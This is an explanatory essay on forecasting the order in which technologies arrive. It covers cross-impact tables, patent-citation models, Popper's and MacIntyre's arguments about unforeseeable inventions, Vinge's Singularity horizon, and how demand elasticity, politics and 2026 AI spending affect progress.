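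Roponen and Salo mention that an analyst can include time by treating an event's date as one of the uncertainties. For example, the analyst could give technology A three possible arrival dates: before 2035, between 2035 and 2050, and later or never. With the same three outcomes for technology B, there are nine combinations. A arrives in an earlier period than B in three of them, and adding up their probabilities gives the chance of that order. When both arrive in the same period, the order remains unknown. This method can capture more than a correlation between dates, since experts could say, for example, that A's arrival before 2035 makes "later or never" much more likely for B.

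### Cost and accuracy

Asking about every pair of n events in both directions takes n² − n judgements. Ten events require 90 and forty require 1,560, and Gordon warns that participants may well fall asleep before they finish. The symmetrical version halves these numbers if each event either happens or doesn't. Adding dates raises them again, so ten technologies with three possible periods each would take 405 judgements. AI systems could make this much cheaper. At the 2025 price of $1.40 a question, 1,560 judgements would cost about $2,200. But cross-impact analysis consists mostly of conditional questions, which these systems have been weak at answering.

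Even a complete table leaves out a lot, because the questions cover only pairs. Whole brain emulation needs scanning, translation software and computing power together, so having two of the three might barely change its chances. Answers about pairs can't fully describe this. Roponen and Salo calculate that eleven uncertainties with three outcomes each produce 177,147 possible futures. Experts could give at most 495 cross-impacts between these uncertainties, too few to determine the probability of each future, so many different forecasts will fit the same answers equally well.

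The main doubt is whether experts can estimate how one event changes another's probability any better than they can estimate each probability separately. Gordon writes that cross-impact analysis assumes they can in some applications, and that "this is unproved". The first trials couldn't settle the question. In 1968 Gordon and Hayward applied their program to the past US decision to deploy Minuteman nuclear missiles and to the future of transport, but they supplied all the estimates themselves.

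Salo and colleagues suggest checking old studies to see how often the outcomes matched the stated cross-impacts. There may be few to check, at least among studies that describe alternative futures. Millett (2014) says in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios* that very few scenario analysts have used cross-impact analysis or probabilities. Until someone does this test, the best-supported use of the method is helping experts discover contradictions in their own beliefs, which Gordon considers a major benefit.

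### Generating a future five years at a time

*Relevant pre-AGI possibilities* (Kokotajlo, 2020), published on the AI Impacts website, lists dozens of events that might happen before AGI and could affect how it turns out. They include cheap energy, accurate brain scanning, better persuasion tools, a global catastrophe, and software that can write code, which has since arrived.

Many of the technologies on the list would affect one another. Kokotajlo notes that specialised AI research tools might help to produce several of the others. Brain–computer interfaces might speed up lie detection as well as AI research. The prerequisites of brain emulation could arrive decades apart. For example, scientists had mapped every connection between the neurons of a tiny worm, *C. elegans*, long before 2020, but in that year they still couldn't simulate its behaviour accurately.

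Kokotajlo and his colleague Asya Bergal added a button that generates a random future. The user gives each event a probability of happening before advanced AGI, and the program decides each one separately. When Kokotajlo tried it, the futures seemed too crazy, which convinced him that his probabilities were generally too high. (He had spent only a few seconds on each of the preset values and asks readers not to take them seriously.)

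The program treats events as independent. For instance, its list includes both rapid progress and stagnation in computing hardware. If someone gives the first a 30% chance and the second a 40% chance, both will appear in 12% of the generated futures, although they could hardly both be true of the same period. Events that ought to occur together will also appear separately too often. Kokotajlo suggests discarding any future that seems silly, or flipping a coin to choose between two contradictory events.

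He also gives a better method. The user enters the probability that each event will happen in the next five years, presses the button, and treats the result as what happened. The user then revises all the probabilities for the following five years in light of those events and repeats the process. Kokotajlo used a separate random number to decide whether AGI arrived each year.

Generating a history step by step avoids much of the trouble with cross-impact tables. Because events are added in order, earlier ones can affect later ones but not the reverse. At each step the user considers everything that has happened so far, so they can account for the combined effects of three or more events. The method also works against a habit Kokotajlo noticed in himself, of imagining a striking future and then inventing a past to justify it.

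The method still treats events within the same five years as independent, so it provides little information about technologies that arrive close together. It is also slow. Each run produces one history, so estimating the chance that one technology arrives before another takes many runs. For twenty events over thirty years, a user would make up to 120 judgements per run, or 12,000 for a hundred runs. If the same person makes all the judgements, a mistaken belief about how two technologies interact will affect every run.

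### Evidence from patents

Researchers can use patents to study links between technologies without asking experts, because each patent cites earlier ones it builds on or resembles. In *Technological interdependencies predict innovation dynamics*, Pichler, Lafond and Farmer (2020) sorted 9.8 million US patents granted between 1836 and 2017 into about 650 fields and measured how much each field cited every other. They then tested whether a field grows faster when the fields it cites are growing fast, measuring growth as the change in the number of new patents.

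Pichler and colleagues found that fields whose patents in 2000 mostly cited fast-growing fields tended to grow fast themselves over the next ten years. When they reassigned the citation links at random, the relationship disappeared, so a general boom in patenting can't explain it. The economist Daron Acemoglu and his colleagues had earlier found a similar link between the numbers of patents in connected fields. But those numbers change slowly and are easy to predict anyway, so a link between growth rates is stronger evidence.

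Pichler and colleagues then built a model in which a field's long-run growth rate is

g = a + β × (average growth of the fields it cites, including itself)

The average gives more weight to the fields that a given field cites most. The term a reflects the growth of that field's own research effort, and β is the strength of the links between fields.

In one example, two technologies each draw half of their knowledge from the other. β is 0.5, and a is 1% for the first technology and 2.5% for the second, so the first grows at 2.75% a year and the second at 4.25%. If research effort on the first technology starts growing twice as fast, a for that technology rises to 2%. Its growth rate then rises to 4.25%, and the second technology's rises to 4.75% with no change in its own research.

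In the real data, β was between 0.85 and 0.94, depending on whether growth was measured over one, five or ten years. If β were above 1, growth in the model would reinforce itself and keep accelerating. The one-year model implied that five fields, including multipurpose hand tools, would benefit more from extra research in another field than from the same increase in their own.

To test the model as a forecasting tool, Pichler and colleagues fitted it to data up to 2002 and predicted the number of patents in each field for every year from 2003 to 2017. They compared it with a standard method that extends each field's own past. When they gave the model the neighbouring fields' actual future growth rates, its percentage errors were on average 28 points smaller than the standard method's. No real forecaster would have that information, but without it the errors were still about 20 points smaller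 on average. Without the future growth rates, the model did better in 63% of fields and significantly worse in 18%.

Citations are an imperfect measure of how much one technology depends on another, because they are affected by patent law, the examination process, and citation habits that vary between fields and over time. *A new mapping of technological interdependence* (2023) instead uses the text of 6.5 million patent abstracts to measure the links between 128 sectors. With either method, two fields may grow together because they share customers or funding, not because one helps the other. Randomly reassigning the links rules out a boom that affects every field equally as the explanation, but not one that affects only related fields.

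The patent data therefore support the idea behind cross-impact analysis, that knowing what is happening in one technology can improve a forecast for another. They don't support any particular expert's figures or give arrival dates. A field can produce thousands of patents for decades before anyone makes a working product, and Pichler and colleagues say researchers still need to find out how patenting translates into lower costs. Their model also uses a fixed list of current fields, so it can't predict the effects of a new one.

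## Can a forecast allow for inventions nobody has thought of?

Forecasters can allow for such inventions, but only in general terms. They can predict that some device will do a certain job, or leave room for surprises, without knowing what anyone will invent. They can't list a specific invention before someone has conceived it, or estimate how it would affect the technologies they do list. The philosophers Karl Popper and Alasdair MacIntyre thought that logic imposes this limit. If they were right, better methods couldn't remove it.

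### Popper's argument

Popper was attacking historicism, his name for the belief that history follows laws from which we can predict its course. One of his main examples was Marx's theory that capitalism must give way to socialism. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he set out his refutation in five steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
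2. We cannot predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
3. Therefore, we cannot predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore, there can be no theory that predicts history in the way that physics predicts physical events.
5. Historicism therefore has a mistaken aim, and it collapses.

The argument depends mostly on step 2. Popper defended this step by saying that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". *Can we predict the future course of history?* explains this with the example of the internet. If someone in 1957 had clearly understood what the internet would be and how it would work, that idea would have been part of the knowledge of 1957, not a future discovery.

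*Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"* (McDonough, 2021) illustrates step 3 with Thomas Malthus, who predicted that population growth would lead to mass starvation. Malthus relied on the science of his day and couldn't know what people would later learn about producing food and controlling population. McDonough also points out that publishing a forecast adds to knowledge. Capitalists could read about the weaknesses Marx saw in capitalism and change their practices to prevent a revolution.

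Popper conceded that his defence of step 2 was not a proof, but he said he had one, and he published it in *The Open Universe* (1982). It is meant to show that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. Roughly, a machine could find out exactly what it will conclude next year only by working through next year's reasoning, and it would finish too late for the result to count as a prediction. Popper thought the same was true of a society of predictors, so having one machine predict another would not help.

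Even if Popper's proof is sound, it covers only the content of future results. An engineer can often predict that a computer will finish a calculation by noon without knowing the answer. Popper also accepted that economists can predict what will happen under stated conditions. He ruled out predicting historical developments only so far as new knowledge may influence them, but it may influence most of what technology forecasters want to predict.

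### MacIntyre's wheel

MacIntyre built his version on an example of Popper's. Two people in the Old Stone Age are discussing the future, and one predicts that someone will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first describes the rim, spokes, hub and axle, then realises that nobody will invent the wheel, because he has just done it. To predict an invention fully, a forecaster has to describe it, and describing a radically new idea amounts to inventing it.

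This applies to ideas, not to working machines. When the conversation ends, nobody has made a wheel, and the two people could sensibly disagree about when someone will. Many forecasts concern technologies at this stage, such as whole brain emulation, which people have described in detail but not built.

MacIntyre also limited his claim to radically new ideas. He didn't count Jules Verne's flying machines as a counterexample, because anyone who knows what a bird is and what a machine is can put the two together. If W. Brian Arthur is right that all inventions combine existing technologies, MacIntyre's argument may cover few inventions. But forecasters can't examine every combination, and someone has to notice which ones make sense. Witt (2009), in *Propositions about novelty*, gives the example of selling petrol and convenience goods together, which looks obvious now. American convenience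 stores began selling petrol in the 1960s, and European petrol stations began selling convenience goods about a decade later.

MacIntyre also argued that no program could predict which unproved statements mathematicians would prove within ten years, even if it only had to identify some of them. He based this on Alonzo Church's 1936 proof that no mechanical procedure can decide, for every statement in a system rich enough to express arithmetic, whether it has a proof. His conclusion doesn't follow, because Church's result only rules out a procedure that is right about every statement. A forecaster can also give a 30% chance that someone will prove a theorem without any idea how the proof will go.

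In an earlier paper, *Predictability and Explanation in the Social Sciences* (1972), MacIntyre had concluded more broadly that social science could never give scientific explanations because its subject matter isn't predictable enough. Morrison (1972), in *Do Social Events Defy Scientific Prediction?*, rejected this position, which would rule out social science altogether. Taylor (1972), in *A Response to MacIntyre*, agreed with much of MacIntyre's position but attributed the unpredictability of many events to how people interpret themselves, which partly makes those events what they are. Something similar happens when people decide what a new device is for. American telephone companies, for example, spent decades promoting the telephone mainly for business and practical errands before they embraced its use for social chat.

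### What forecasters can still predict

A forecaster can often predict what a device will do without knowing how it will work. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* notes that some people at the start of the twentieth century predicted television without knowing how to build one. The AI researchers surveyed in 2016 gave their forecasts before Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. Their median date for when AI would write a good school essay was still only three years too late.

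Forecasters can also predict how fast performance will improve. Engineers made many unforeseen discoveries during the periods covered by Farmer and Lafond's cost forecasts, but the forecast errors grew much as the formula predicted. Popper would have replied that a trend, unlike a law, lasts only as long as the conditions behind it. That is a good reason to doubt a trend over fifty years, though it can still be useful over ten.

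The article from Mises Wire also argues that step 2 is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means knowledge that nobody has yet, then nobody has it now, but this doesn't show that there will be any. The article compares Popper to a professor who tells a class that they will get some exam questions wrong because nobody can know an answer they don't know. The professor is right about such questions but hasn't shown that the exam contains any. The article does predict that unforeseen discoveries will influence history, but it bases this on past evidence, not logic.

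It also argues that we might know some things about the future even if we can't know everything important. A defender of Popper could answer that an unforeseen discovery might overturn any particular forecast, so we can't tell which ones are safe. That is a good reason not to be certain of a forecast, but we can still assign it a probability. Some forecasts are also much safer than others. A new discovery is much more likely to upset a forecast of the best battery in 2045 than one of the number of sixty-year-olds that year.

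Other philosophers defend more modest conclusions. Daniel Little, in *Revisiting Popper* (2009), agrees with Popper that sociology and economics can't supply general theories that predict large historical changes. Rescher, in *The problem of future knowledge* (2012), argues that much of what people will know in the future can't be known today. On either view, forecasts of the Singularity deserve less confidence than forecasts of solar panel prices, but neither view implies that forecasting the Singularity is contradictory.

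### When a technology is missing from the list

In a cross-impact table or a computer simulation, a technology that isn't on the list has no effect at all on the forecast. Suppose a simulation gives technology A a 70% chance of arriving before technology B. It leaves out an invention that has a 20% chance of appearing and would cut A's chance to 20% if it did. If the 70% is right for futures without the invention, A's overall chance is

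(0.8 × 70%) + (0.2 × 20%) = 60%

Correcting an expert's forecast this way is riskier. An expert who says 70% may already have allowed for surprises, and taking off another ten points would then count them twice.

Some technologies are missing from forecasts because nobody has conceived of them, and others because forecasters overlooked them. In 1937 the National Resources Committee, a US government body, published *Technological Trends and National Policy*, which singled out about a dozen inventions. They included television, synthetic rubber and the mechanical cotton picker, but not nuclear reactors, antibiotics or jet engines. Nobody could have described Fermi's uranium reactor in 1937, because scientists discovered nuclear fission only at the end of 1938. But Alexander Fleming had reported penicillin's effect on bacteria in 1929, and Frank Whittle had applied for a patent on his jet engine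 in 1930. Of these three omissions, Popper's and MacIntyre's arguments therefore apply only to the reactor.

Asking more people can help forecasters find inventions they have overlooked. Witt points out that something new to one group may already be familiar to another. The scientists who cloned Dolly the sheep, for instance, had known about her for seven months when the news of her birth surprised the world. But companies and governments often keep their most important work secret, so even a very wide survey will miss some of it.

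### Unimagined solutions and unimagined obstacles

Forecasters can also misjudge technologies that are on the list by assuming that they will always work as they do now. In *Technology Forecasting*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen argues that critics tend to find one step that looks too hard and conclude that the whole technology will fail. But developers can replace the step, find a way around it or redefine the problem, so the technology fails only if every possible approach fails.

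Gwern suggests that long exponential trends may be a series of S-shaped curves, in which a new technology takes over as an old one reaches its limits. Vacuum tubes are one of his examples. Physics limited how small they could get, but computers kept shrinking because engineers switched to transistors. A trend may therefore continue even if the current technology will soon stop improving.

Gwern uses the same reasoning to predict which of two proposed ways to produce human genomes with chosen traits will arrive first. Iterated embryo selection would breed many generations in the laboratory by repeatedly turning stem cells into eggs and sperm and back again. Genome synthesis would assemble the DNA from scratch. Iterated embryo selection had a considerable head start when he wrote, but he bet on genome synthesis because there are many ways to assemble DNA and probably only one effective way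 to convert the cells.

Having many routes helps less if they share an obstacle. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that scientists would learn to release fusion energy in a controlled way within two decades. Researchers were already trying several routes, as Gwern advises, using magnetic devices such as pinches, stellarators and mirror machines. In all of these the hot gas became unstable or leaked out, and it proved much harder to confine than they had hoped. Twenty years later, no fusion device had produced more energy than it consumed.

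Gwern does tell forecasters to look for physical limits and unavoidable steps. This helps with known obstacles but not with ones nobody has encountered yet. His main historical examples are successes, such as flight, the light bulb, the atomic bomb and the Moon landings. A fair test of his argument would also include projects that tried many routes and failed.

Overlooking solutions makes forecasts too late or too pessimistic, and overlooking obstacles makes them too early. Fye and colleagues found that events happened earlier than forecast about as often as later. The two mistakes may therefore roughly balance across many forecasts, but that helps little when forecasting any one technology.

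### Three ways to allow for surprises

A forecaster can predict a function instead of a design. Japan's experts, for example, would have done better to predict fast international data links than to predict ISDN. This works only if people already want the function. In 1960, few forecasters would have thought to ask when people would be able to search billions of web pages. If the function is too broad, such as "better communication", almost anything will count as success. Predicting only the function also leaves out side effects. Reactors and solar panels both generate electricity, but only reactors produce plutonium, so the two affect other technologies very differently.

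Another remedy is to reserve some probability for "something else". Asked which technology will first do a certain job, a forecaster might give A 45%, B 35% and anything not on the list 20%. This stops A and B from sharing the full 100% just because nobody can name another candidate. Choosing the size of the reserve is difficult. In a 1978 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and his colleagues asked people why a car might fail to start. When the researchers removed major causes from the list, people raised their estimate for "all other problems" by far less than they should have. Car mechanics made the same mistake. A forecaster who relies on intuition will therefore probably reserve too little. Even a well-chosen reserve doesn't show how the unknown technology would affect the others.

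Forecasters can get a less arbitrary figure from base rates. Suppose 10 of the 50 most important technologies of 2020 were on nobody's list in 1990. A forecaster might then expect about a fifth of the important technologies of 2050 to be missing from today's lists. I. J. Good, who proposed the intelligence explosion, published a related statistical method in 1953, based on an idea from Alan Turing. If a naturalist has caught 100 butterflies and 12 of them are the only ones of their species in the catch, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is about 12%.

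The method assumes that the next butterfly comes from the same population as the others. But each invention changes what people can invent next, so the rate of surprises may change, especially if AI takes over more research. Judges must also decide, with hindsight, which technologies were important. The most practical base rate may be the record of past forecasting errors, because it already includes the effects of inventions that nobody foresaw. A forecaster can use that record to widen the range of dates without having to identify future inventions.

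### Can the Singularity have a date if nobody can see past it?

Vinge's prediction horizon sets a different limit, because it concerns events shaped by minds greater than ours. Popper and MacIntyre were concerned with ideas that nobody has had yet, including ones that people could easily understand. If nobody can foresee what happens after the Singularity, it might seem that nobody can foresee the Singularity either.

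But the date depends on what happens before the horizon. Parents can know roughly when a baby is due without knowing what the child will do as an adult. Vinge based his dates largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, which was already visible in 1993. In *Excerpts from The Spike*, the Australian writer Damien Broderick describes the Singularity as the place where the future becomes "completely opaque", then asks when it is due. Some enthusiasts had formed a "2014 Club". That year passed without a Singularity, but it was consistent to name a year for it while holding that what comes afterward can't be predicted.

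If Vinge was right about the horizon, it rules out forecasts for some dates. Kurzweil predicts human-level AI for 2029 and the Singularity for 2045. If machines surpass people soon after 2029, minds greater than ours will shape most of the years in between, which puts 2045, but not 2029, past the horizon. Someone who accepts Vinge's argument should therefore trust the later date much less, and not only because it is further away.

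Vinge may also have underestimated how much people could predict about events after the Singularity. A beginner can't predict a strong chess program's next move but can safely predict that it will win. Similarly, people could predict some results of a superhuman mind's actions if they knew its goals, though much less if they were unsure of them. Either way, they could expect it to obey the laws of physics.

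Popper's problem still applies before the horizon, because building greater-than-human minds may require discoveries that nobody has made. A trend may give a useful date if progress comes from thousands of small improvements, since those that arrive early will partly offset those that arrive late. But if progress depends on one radically new idea, forecasters can't use the trend to predict when someone will have it. Hardware was therefore easier for Vinge to forecast than software, where he expected false starts but could not use a trend to predict how many.

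In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* (2005), Vinge presented the Singularity as one of several scenarios and called it the most likely non-disastrous one. He didn't say how likely the disasters were, so we can't get a probability for the Singularity from his ranking. In his hardware scenario for the Singularity, exponential growth continues at least long enough to create humanity's successors.

### How an unknown invention could change the forecast

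An unknown invention could bring the Singularity forward, for example by letting people train a powerful AI on a single home computer. Another could prevent it, such as a weapon that destroys industrial civilisation, or a cheap way to detect AI training anywhere in the world, which would make a ban much easier to enforce.

These possibilities don't simply cancel out. Suppose a forecaster gives the Singularity a 10% chance of happening by 2030, a 50% chance by 2045 and a 90% chance of ever happening. The forecaster then reserves 20% for futures in which an unlisted invention has a decisive effect. The invention prevents the Singularity in half of those futures, causes it by 2030 in a quarter, and causes it between 2030 and 2045 in the remaining quarter.

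| The Singularity happens | Original forecast | Allowing for an unknown invention |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 10% | 13% |
| By 2045 | 50% | 50% |
| Ever | 90% | 82% |

Allowing for unknown inventions makes an early Singularity more likely and raises the chance that it never happens from 10% to 18%. The chance by 2045 stays the same, so a reader who saw only the median date couldn't tell that the forecast had allowed for them. These figures depend on the assumptions. If most unknown inventions were likely to speed things up, the median would also move earlier.

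An invention could also make the question irrelevant. People once debated when the world would adopt a common second language such as Esperanto, but good machine translation makes the answer matter much less. Similarly, the Singularity might stop being a useful idea if people learned to raise their own intelligence along with that of their machines. "Greater than human" would then have no fixed meaning, and historians might disagree about whether the Singularity had happened. A forecaster could add "the question no longer makes sense" as a possible outcome but would have very little evidence for choosing its probability.

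## How do money, demand and politics change what arrives first?

Money, demand and politics can stop a working technology from spreading while a less advanced one takes its place, and they can halt the progress that a forecast relies on. Cost, weak demand and social obstacles were among the reasons that forecasts in Japan's surveys failed. Yet most forecasting methods assume that investors, customers and governments will keep behaving much as they have before.

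### Concorde and the jumbo jet

Boeing's 747 first flew in February 1969, three weeks before Concorde, the supersonic airliner that Britain and France developed. Many people in the industry expected supersonic planes to take over long-distance passenger travel. Boeing even put the 747's cockpit above the main deck so that airlines could load cargo through the nose once their passengers had moved to faster planes.

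From 1976, Concorde carried paying passengers at twice the speed of sound. But it used roughly as much fuel to cross the Atlantic as a 747 carrying three or four times as many people. Its sonic boom was also so loud that the United States banned civilian supersonic flight over land in 1973. Only fourteen Concordes entered airline service, while Boeing built more than 1,500 747s. The last Concorde retired in 2003.

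Supersonic travel became practical in the 1970s but did not come into wide use. To predict how widely it would be used, forecasters needed to know how many passengers would pay for the extra speed and how much noise everyone else would accept.

The same thing happens with ordinary goods. In *Singularity draft review (crossposted at CT)* (2005), the economist John Quiggin complained that his copy of Kurzweil's book took six weeks to arrive from the United States, about as long as delivery by steamship would have taken in his great-grandfather's time. Air freight had existed for decades, but it would have cost him as much as the book.

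### Nuclear explosives for digging and mining

Kahn and Wiener's list for the year 2000 included nuclear explosives for mining, which was a reasonable guess in 1967. Five years earlier, a US government programme called Project Plowshare had set off a 104-kiloton bomb under the Nevada desert to test whether nuclear explosives could dig harbours and canals. The blast moved about 12 million tons of earth. Between 1967 and 1973, engineers exploded bombs deep underground in New Mexico and Colorado to release natural gas from dense rock. The explosions released gas, but it was slightly radioactive and never went on sale.

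A 1963 treaty had already banned explosions that spread radioactive debris beyond a country's borders, which made it very hard to dig a canal this way. In 1974 Colorado's voters changed the state constitution to require a statewide vote before any further nuclear explosion. The US government ended the programme in 1977.

The Soviet Union later carried out more than a hundred nuclear explosions for civilian purposes, including several that put out burning gas wells. American engineers also knew how to use the technology, but only the Soviet Union put it to practical use. Politics was part of the reason, but the American gas wells also produced less than their backers had hoped. Companies later released gas from dense rock by hydraulic fracturing, which pumps in fluid at high pressure.

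### Choosing the order deliberately

Governments can also try to make one technology arrive before another. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, called this differential technological development. He doubted that people could block a dangerous technology forever, but he thought they could slow it down and speed up the technologies that protect against it, so that the protection comes first.

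In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considered whether it would be better for superintelligence or molecular nanotechnology to arrive first. Suppose nanotechnology has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and superintelligence has a 20% chance. If nanotechnology comes first, people face both dangers, and the total risk is 28%. If superintelligence comes first and goes well, it might make nanotechnology safe, leaving a total risk of 20%. But people would have longer to prepare for superintelligence if it came second. If the extra time cut the risk from superintelligence to 10%, the total risk with nanotechnology first would be 19%, slightly lower than with superintelligence first. The best order therefore depends on how well people would use the extra time.

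*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) applies the idea by advising governments and research funders to advance three kinds of technology early: ones that make a risky technology safer, ones that defend against it, and substitutes that provide the same benefits with less risk. Solar power is one such substitute, for coal. Governments subsidised solar panels long after coal was in wide use, so the approach can work even when the risky technology has a long head start.

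The approach requires some ability to forecast, because funders have to identify the risky technology and its remedy before either arrives. They need only a fair idea of which is coming first and whether money or rules could change that, not accurate dates. Sandbrink and colleagues think such forecasts are sometimes possible. Rivalry between countries is a serious obstacle, since if one country delays a technology, another may develop it anyway, as happened with civilian nuclear explosives.

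### Quiggin's knife-edge

Continued progress also depends on money. Chipmakers pay for new factories largely with what customers spent on earlier chips. The economist Arnold Kling reports that the Finnish researcher Ilkka Tuomi argued similarly about Moore's law, saying that computing improves in response to demand and that forecasters shouldn't treat the improvement as coming from outside the economy.

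Quiggin's argument is about how spending on computing changes as computing gets cheaper. He sketched it in *Elasticity and progress* in July 2005, then used it in his review of Kurzweil. He reprinted the review in October 2026, explaining that it already contained the analysis he wanted to apply to AI and economic growth.

The price elasticity of demand measures how strongly buyers respond to a change in price. If it is 1, halving the price doubles the amount people buy, so total spending stays the same. Spending rises as the price falls if the elasticity is above 1, and falls if it is below 1. When the elasticity, ε, is constant,

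new spending = old spending × (new price / old price)^(1 − ε)

Suppose computing accounts for 3% of all spending in an economy whose total spending doesn't change. Suppose also that the price of computing then halves every two years for twenty years, falling to about a thousandth of its starting level.

| Elasticity | Amount of computing people buy | Spending on computing | Share of the economy |
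|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 times as much | Falls to 1/32 | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 512 times as much | Halves | 1.5% |
| 1 | 1,024 times as much | Unchanged | 3% |
| 1.1 | 2,048 times as much | Doubles | 6% |
| 1.5 | 32,768 times as much | Rises 32-fold | 96% |

If the elasticity stays above 1, computers take over more and more of what people do, and those activities start improving as fast as computers. Quiggin's example is communications, where productivity had grown by 4% or 5% a year for decades. Around 1990, progress jumped to 70% a year for the kinds of communication that could go digital. He thought a few years of such growth across the economy would make most economic calculations irrelevant, even if it was not exactly Kurzweil's Singularity. If the elasticity stays below 1, computing becomes almost free and stops adding much to growth. Quiggin calls steady growth of about 3% a year a "knife-edge"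 path because it requires an elasticity very close to 1.

Computing's contribution to growth is roughly its share of the economy times its rate of improvement. If its price halves every two years, a dollar buys about 41% more computing each year. That adds about 1.2 percentage points to annual growth if computing is 3% of the economy, and would add about 12 if it were 30%.

The table suggests that the knife-edge is less sharp than its name implies. At an elasticity of 1.1, computing's share only doubles in twenty years, so an economy could stay near its old path for decades even if the elasticity isn't exactly 1. In 2005, Quiggin estimated it at a bit above 1. A reader commenting on his *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2005), an early version of the argument, objected that it must be clearly higher, because computing had spread from a few government machines in the 1940s to every car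 and phone. But the wider economy didn't speed up in the years that followed. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, American growth stayed on its earlier trend from 2002 to 2024 and exceeded 3.5% only in 2004 and 2021.

The price elasticity of demand can also change, which is a greater difficulty for forecasters. If AI could do almost any job, companies could spend on computing what they now spend on wages, and demand would respond far more strongly to price than it does now. Forecasters therefore can't use past elasticity to predict whether such an AI will arrive. It is more useful for judging whether customers will keep paying for progress until then.

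### Is demand for AI on the edge?

In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $210 billion on data centres and other long-term assets, 84% more than a year earlier. Fitzgerald (2026) adds up the companies' full-year plans in *Follow the CAPEX* and gets $720–740 billion. These figures show how much demand the companies expect, but estimating the elasticity requires data on what customers spend as prices fall.

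AI companies usually charge developers by the token, a piece of text often shorter than a word. OpenRouter is a marketplace where developers buy access to many companies' models. Between early January and mid-November 2026, its paid token use rose 44-fold, while the average price fell 83% and spending rose 7.6-fold, according to EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026). If lower prices caused all the extra use, the price elasticity of demand was about 2.2. But OpenRouter's own measure of elasticity fell from 5.5 in the second quarter to 1.2 in the fourth. In the latest four-week comparison, token use rose 39% and spending hardly changed.

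Flat spending at falling prices means an elasticity of about 1. The investor Paul Kedrosky (2026), in *Chart of the Day*, mistakenly describes the elasticity as falling ever closer to zero. At zero, people would buy no extra tokens, and spending would fall as fast as the price.

Quiggin (2026) reposted his review, *The singularity and the knife-edge*, in late November with a link to Kedrosky's post. He wrote that either superintelligent agents would make AI grow until it took over the economy, or AI would transform a few fields, such as coding and mathematics, and most of the money invested in data centres would be lost. He found the second outcome "a bit more plausible". That outcome doesn't require an elasticity below 1, since flat revenue would be bad enough for companies that built data centres expecting rapid growth.

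Other figures look better for the AI companies. In *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?*, the venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue grew 13.6-fold to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. He also estimates an elasticity of 4.3 from data collected by Ramp, which tracks its business customers' spending. However, Ramp's token use rose 11.1-fold and spending 4.7-fold, which implies an elasticity of about 2.8.

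All of these estimates are probably too high, because they attribute the whole increase in use to lower prices. Models also improved, and more companies learned how to use them. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) tries to isolate the effect of price by measuring how daily price differences between providers of the same model affected demand. It estimates a short-run elasticity just above 1. Even that could be too high for the whole market, since a provider that cuts its price may take customers from another provider. But a company may need months to design a product around cheaper AI, and daily data would miss that extra demand.

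Dubach (2026), in *Jevons Paradox in AI*, describes how lower prices could leave total spending on AI unchanged or raise it. A bank that has set aside $2 million for AI to review contracts will probably still spend it all after a tenfold price cut and review ten times as many contracts, which is an elasticity of 1. But very cheap tokens let developers build AI agents that call a model hundreds of times for one task, which might raise total spending.

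It's also unclear which price to use. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of a model as good as GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold in two years. But the average price people paid per token changed little during 2025, because they kept switching to better models. Demand for AI was probably well above the knife-edge earlier in 2026 and closer to it by November, at least on OpenRouter.

### Chips, votes and share prices in 2026

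Government policy was also affecting the order in which AI companies release new models. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026). Chinese companies had been using such data centres abroad to run Nvidia chips without importing them.

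Moonshot, the company behind the Kimi models, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Suppose Moonshot had planned a model for next June, and a rival outside China planned a similar one for September. A six-month delay would put the rival first, even if Moonshot's researchers were just as good.

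American voters have made it harder to build data centres. On 3 November they sided against the industry in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures in ten states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Opponents complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution. Unlike Colorado's statewide vote on nuclear explosions, these measures apply only locally, so companies may build elsewhere, though that can take time if the new site needs power lines and permits.

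Then AI shares fell. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, which includes many technology companies, dropped 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record (The Next Web, 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...*). Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) reports that investors worried about financing, the returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data centre construction.

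A fall in share prices makes it harder to raise money, though it doesn't close any data centres. This matters more than it would have a year earlier. According to Fitzgerald, the four largest spenders' combined free cash flow (the cash left after running costs and investment) fell 70% in a year, to about $62 billion. These companies had signalled even higher spending for 2027, but that was before share prices fell in November.

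### Does adoption limit the pace of change?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the economy over decades, however fast the models improve. They treat invention, product development and adoption by people and organisations as separate stages, with adoption the slowest. Hospitals and banks must test new systems, retrain staff and satisfy regulators. Similarly, factory owners could buy electric motors from the 1880s but saw large gains in productivity only in the 1920s, after many had redesigned their factories around the motors.

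Narayanan and Kapoor also think the outside world slows product development. For example, a company can't collect millions of miles of driving data quickly, and it can't safely speed up the collection by putting unreliable cars on the road.

The main reply is that an AI company can skip most of these delays when it uses AI for its own research. It already owns the model, its staff know how to use it, and no regulator has to approve each experiment. *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario co-written by Daniel Kokotajlo, describes a fictional company that uses its best systems to speed up AI research before the public can use them.

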